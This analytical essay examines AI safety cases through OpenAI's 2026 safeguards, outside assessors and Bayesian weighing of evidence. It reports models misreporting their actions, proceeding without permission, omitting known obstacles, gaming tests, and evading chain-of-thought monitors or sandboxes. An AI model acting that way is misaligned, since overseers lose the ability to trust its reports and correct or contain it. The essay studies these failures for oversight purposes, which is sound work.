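The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly, which would make the reasoning less informative to monitors that read it later. A clean monitoring record may therefore be weaker evidence of safety if graders saw the reasoning during training.

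As thezvi notes, the list seems to be missing a useful item, which is to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. A blocked attempt does no harm, but it is strong evidence about the model. If a developer records only actual harm, a good sandbox will make a bad model look better than it is. He considers the list aspirational and much better than current practice, but he doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

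### Layers that change with the stage

In November, OpenAI explained that at each stage it judges whether its protections, taken together, are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It has not published a formula for this judgement. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the result, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation oversees the process.

The main support for the conclusion changes from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, with alignment tests as additional evidence. When employees or customers use the model, it needs wider access to be useful. The sandbox therefore offers less protection, and the argument depends more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

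This also changes the kind of evidence an assessor has to weigh. She can check directly whether a training cluster has a live internet connection, but she has to infer a model's alignment from its behaviour in tests and in use. So as access widens, OpenAI's case depends more on behavioural results, and a mistake about them would do more harm.

Results about the sandbox also have this problem. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. As with the fictional robotics company's agent, the models' failure to escape is reassuring only if they tried their hardest.

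OpenAI recognises some of the dependence between layers. It notes that monitoring works only if a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing, and it measures this property, which it calls monitorability, during training and before deployment. Alignment tests that rely on reading the model's reasoning need the same property. A model that stopped writing down its intentions could therefore weaken both the evidence that it is aligned and the monitor meant to catch it if it isn't. Cutting the cluster off from the internet would still prevent some of the damage a misaligned model could do.

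A layer can also be independent because of where engineers put it. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own shutdown mechanism. Someone still has to decide to use it. During an incident in September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. A faster switch would have shortened only the part of that delay after someone decided to stop the run.

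### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the date of the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less truthful than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken, and more prone to press on with tasks without asking for permission. Mint adds that the model had improved in other areas, and that OpenAI faced a choice between making it more persistent and making sure it stayed within its authority.

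OpenAI therefore did not let the improvements make up for the failures. It treated honesty and staying within scope as separate requirements, each with its own bar, rather than as parts of a weighted average. Jain explained that the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

A failure can also outweigh many passes under Bayes' rule. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a certain kind of test 98% of the time and an untrustworthy one passes 60% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, as in the running example. Because trustworthy models rarely fail, a failure has a ratio of 2% / 40%, or one in twenty, which is enough to cancel about six passes. An assessor who starts from even odds would be 99.3% confident that the model is trustworthy after ten independent passes,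 but only 80.5% confident after nine passes and one failure.

OpenAI's results were more direct because misreporting actions and exceeding permission are themselves what a developer wants to prevent, so OpenAI did not have to infer hidden aims from a failed test. If a model often misleads users about what it has done, the claim that it reports honestly is false, whatever the cause.

The tests might still have exaggerated the problem. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described a study of models that often engage in metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about the test or the grader instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look good. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model might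 ignore a warning in a test because it thinks it is supposed to get past it, but obey the same warning in real use.

However, models that did better in these tests also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore give the wrong rate of misbehavior and still be useful for comparing two models. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from a comparison with its predecessor, so it is less vulnerable to this kind of error than a claim about how often the model misbehaves.

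OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The regression may have been smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, or its better results elsewhere may have influenced the decision this time. An outsider would need to know the threshold for each decision to tell these explanations apart.

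Shelving GPT-6.1 may also have been an easy decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. People who use a model for work dislike being misled about what it did. A fault that only a safety team would notice would be a harder test of whether OpenAI will withhold a model because of unfavourable results.

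### Apollo Research's four claims

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working within the company for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. thezvi lists the four claims it will examine:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
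- Demanding tests and attacks by red teams do not draw out subversion.
- No model has attempted subversion while in use within the company.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These four reasons to trust a model are not independent. If an assessor rejects the claim about detectable reasoning, the claims about tests and internal use lose much of their support. A monitoring log with no incidents could mean that the model attempted nothing, or that it attempted something and the monitor missed it. The detectability claim allows the assessor to dismiss the second explanation, so it works as a sideclaim for the step from a clean record to a trustworthy model.

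Reading the model's reasoning matters more in internal use than in tests. In a test, the evaluators set up the opportunity to misbehave and know what misbehavior would look like, so a program can check whether the model copied a forbidden file and doesn't need to read its reasoning. In ordinary work, nobody knows beforehand which of thousands of actions might be subversive. If a small change weakens a piece of code, the model's reasoning may be the only way to tell whether it was sabotage or a mistake.

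Reading more records by hand does not solve this problem. Suppose a model attempts subversion once in every 100,000 sessions. People who read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions would have about a 3% chance of finding an attempt, even if they recognised every one they saw. An automated monitor has to screen the rest, and whether it would flag an attempt again depends on how detectable the attempt is.

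A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this dependence can matter. An assessor starts 50% confident that a model is not subversive. A non-subversive model always has a clean record, both in tests and in internal use. A subversive model has a 20% chance of a clean record in each setting if its reasoning is detectable. If its reasoning is not detectable, monitors can judge only its actions, and the chance is 90%. The two records are otherwise independent. For simplicity, the calculation uses the same chances for tests and internal use.

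| Chance that a subversive model's reasoning is detectable | Confidence after one clean record | Confidence after both | Confidence if she wrongly treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.3% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 80% | 74.6% | 83.8% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 70.2% | 76.8% |
| 0% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 55.2% |

At 80%, the first clean record multiplies her odds by 2.9 and the second by only 1.75. A third record of the same kind would raise her confidence from 83.8% to 86.8%. If she instead became certain that the reasoning was detectable, her two existing records would bring her confidence to 96.2%. Apollo's work on detectability could therefore strengthen the case more than another large batch of clean tests.

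The relevant chance is that of a subversive model openly writing down its plans, which may be much lower than the average across all models. Harmless models have no reason to hide their reasoning, so a high average would be little comfort if it came mostly from them.

The claim about training is the least dependent on the others. Apollo will have access to training data and to records of how OpenAI intervened in training, so its staff can check whether any tasks rewarded deception, without relying on anything the model writes. The claim isn't fully independent, because they will also use reports of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and a monitor that missed subversion in use might have missed it in training too. A model could also develop bad aims that nobody meant to reward. So the absence of a known incentive is a separate reason for confidence, but probably not a strong one.

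In OpenAI's case, detectability makes clean records more convincing and also allows monitors to stop a subversive model before it does harm. If the reasoning turned out not to be detectable, OpenAI would lose part of its evidence that the model was safe and part of its protection against a subversive model.

### What supports detectability so far

After pausing a long-running model this summer, OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a small set of cases from internal use in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is the right sort of test, because the testers knew what the monitor ought to find. But the set could contain only misbehaviour that somebody had noticed, so it would have excluded any subversion that left no visible trace.

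OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, reports less favourable results. In some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, which weakens the claim about tests as well. Thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but concedes that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. An assessor should not apply a detectability figure from an older model to a newer one.

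METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks in July and August examining OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws. OpenAI later said it had fixed these in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Records in which the monitoring flagged nothing deserve less weight if they date from before the fixes, even if no model exploited the flaws.

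OpenAI now wants monitorability to decide more than its own releases. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree to limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a rule would at least start with the claim that supports the others. It would also make an error about monitorability much more serious, because every developer could make the same one.

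### Four assessors and what they may report

The other three assessors could supply some of the independence that Apollo's claims lack. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. If METR searched hard and found none, that would support the claim that little had gone unnoticed. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, so its method differs most from reading what a model writes.

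Goodfire's findings may be the hardest for outsiders to use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment it had proposed.

By late November, Apollo had announced two reports but no findings. One report will cover training incentives, and the other tests, internal use and detectability. This grouping matches how the claims depend on each other, so a reader can treat the second report as one body of evidence instead of three. The four-month assignment began in mid-November, so neither report is likely to be complete before spring 2027.

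The terms of disclosure affect how much readers could rely on a favourable report. As thezvi describes the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal limits what readers can judge. This gives some protection against selective reporting, since readers should learn that something is missing. The rule is stricter for information from conversations with employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

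Access limits what Apollo can find. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argues that talking to employees is how outsiders discover their blind spots. In safety-case terms, employees know about defeaters that nobody has listed. OpenAI replies that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

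These limits matter most for the claim about internal use, because that claim covers everything that happened inside the company. A single confirmed attempt would refute it, but finding none in a sample of the material OpenAI selected can't establish it. The claim about tests is easier to check from outside, since Apollo can run its own tests.

### Whether these count as safety cases

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the AI literature mainly for trying to justify a model after its developers have built it. They argue that in aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. In much of the AI literature, a model counts as safe because its developer looked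 for problems before release and found none. This search is weak evidence if an unsafe model could have recognised the tests or hidden its reasoning.

Feakins and colleagues make several narrower complaints. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack with evidence alone, without an argument for why that evidence is sufficient. In a paper on open problems in the field, Hilton and colleagues divide safety cases by stage, with a separate one for initial training, for example, which makes it easy to miss how a decision at one stage creates a risk at another. Hilton and colleagues also imply that a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a powerful system that nobody fully understands needs a careful organisation around it more than a weak one does.

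Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection to AI safety cases by Greenblatt, who thinks that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead, and that writing a case harms people's reasoning. They answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They would also reject a document written at the end to confirm a decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

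Part of the criticism is out of date or too broad. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues called for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted design, training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's September guidelines apply to training, and Apollo will examine training incentives. But the guidelines have the opposite gap because they leave out deployment, so they still separate the stages, as Feakins and colleagues complain. If monitors flag deception during training, the case for deploying the model should start from doubt about the model's honesty.

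An engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate the effect on the engine, but an AI developer who removes harmful documents from the training data can't calculate how the resulting model will behave, and usually has to test it. The same careful process could produce either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy model, so evidence that a developer followed it probably has a modest likelihood ratio. This, and not only AI researchers' neglect of older methods, is why AI safety cases have to rely more on tests than aerospace ones do.

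This reply doesn't justify relying on tests alone. A model that recognises tests can undermine a hundred of them without changing an intact record of how its developers trained it. In the calculation above, with an 80% chance that subversive reasoning is detectable, two clean records gave 83.8% confidence and a third raised it to 86.8%. If the assessor replaced the third record with a review of the training process that had a likelihood ratio of only 2, her confidence would rise to 91.2%, provided the review's errors were independent of the monitors'.
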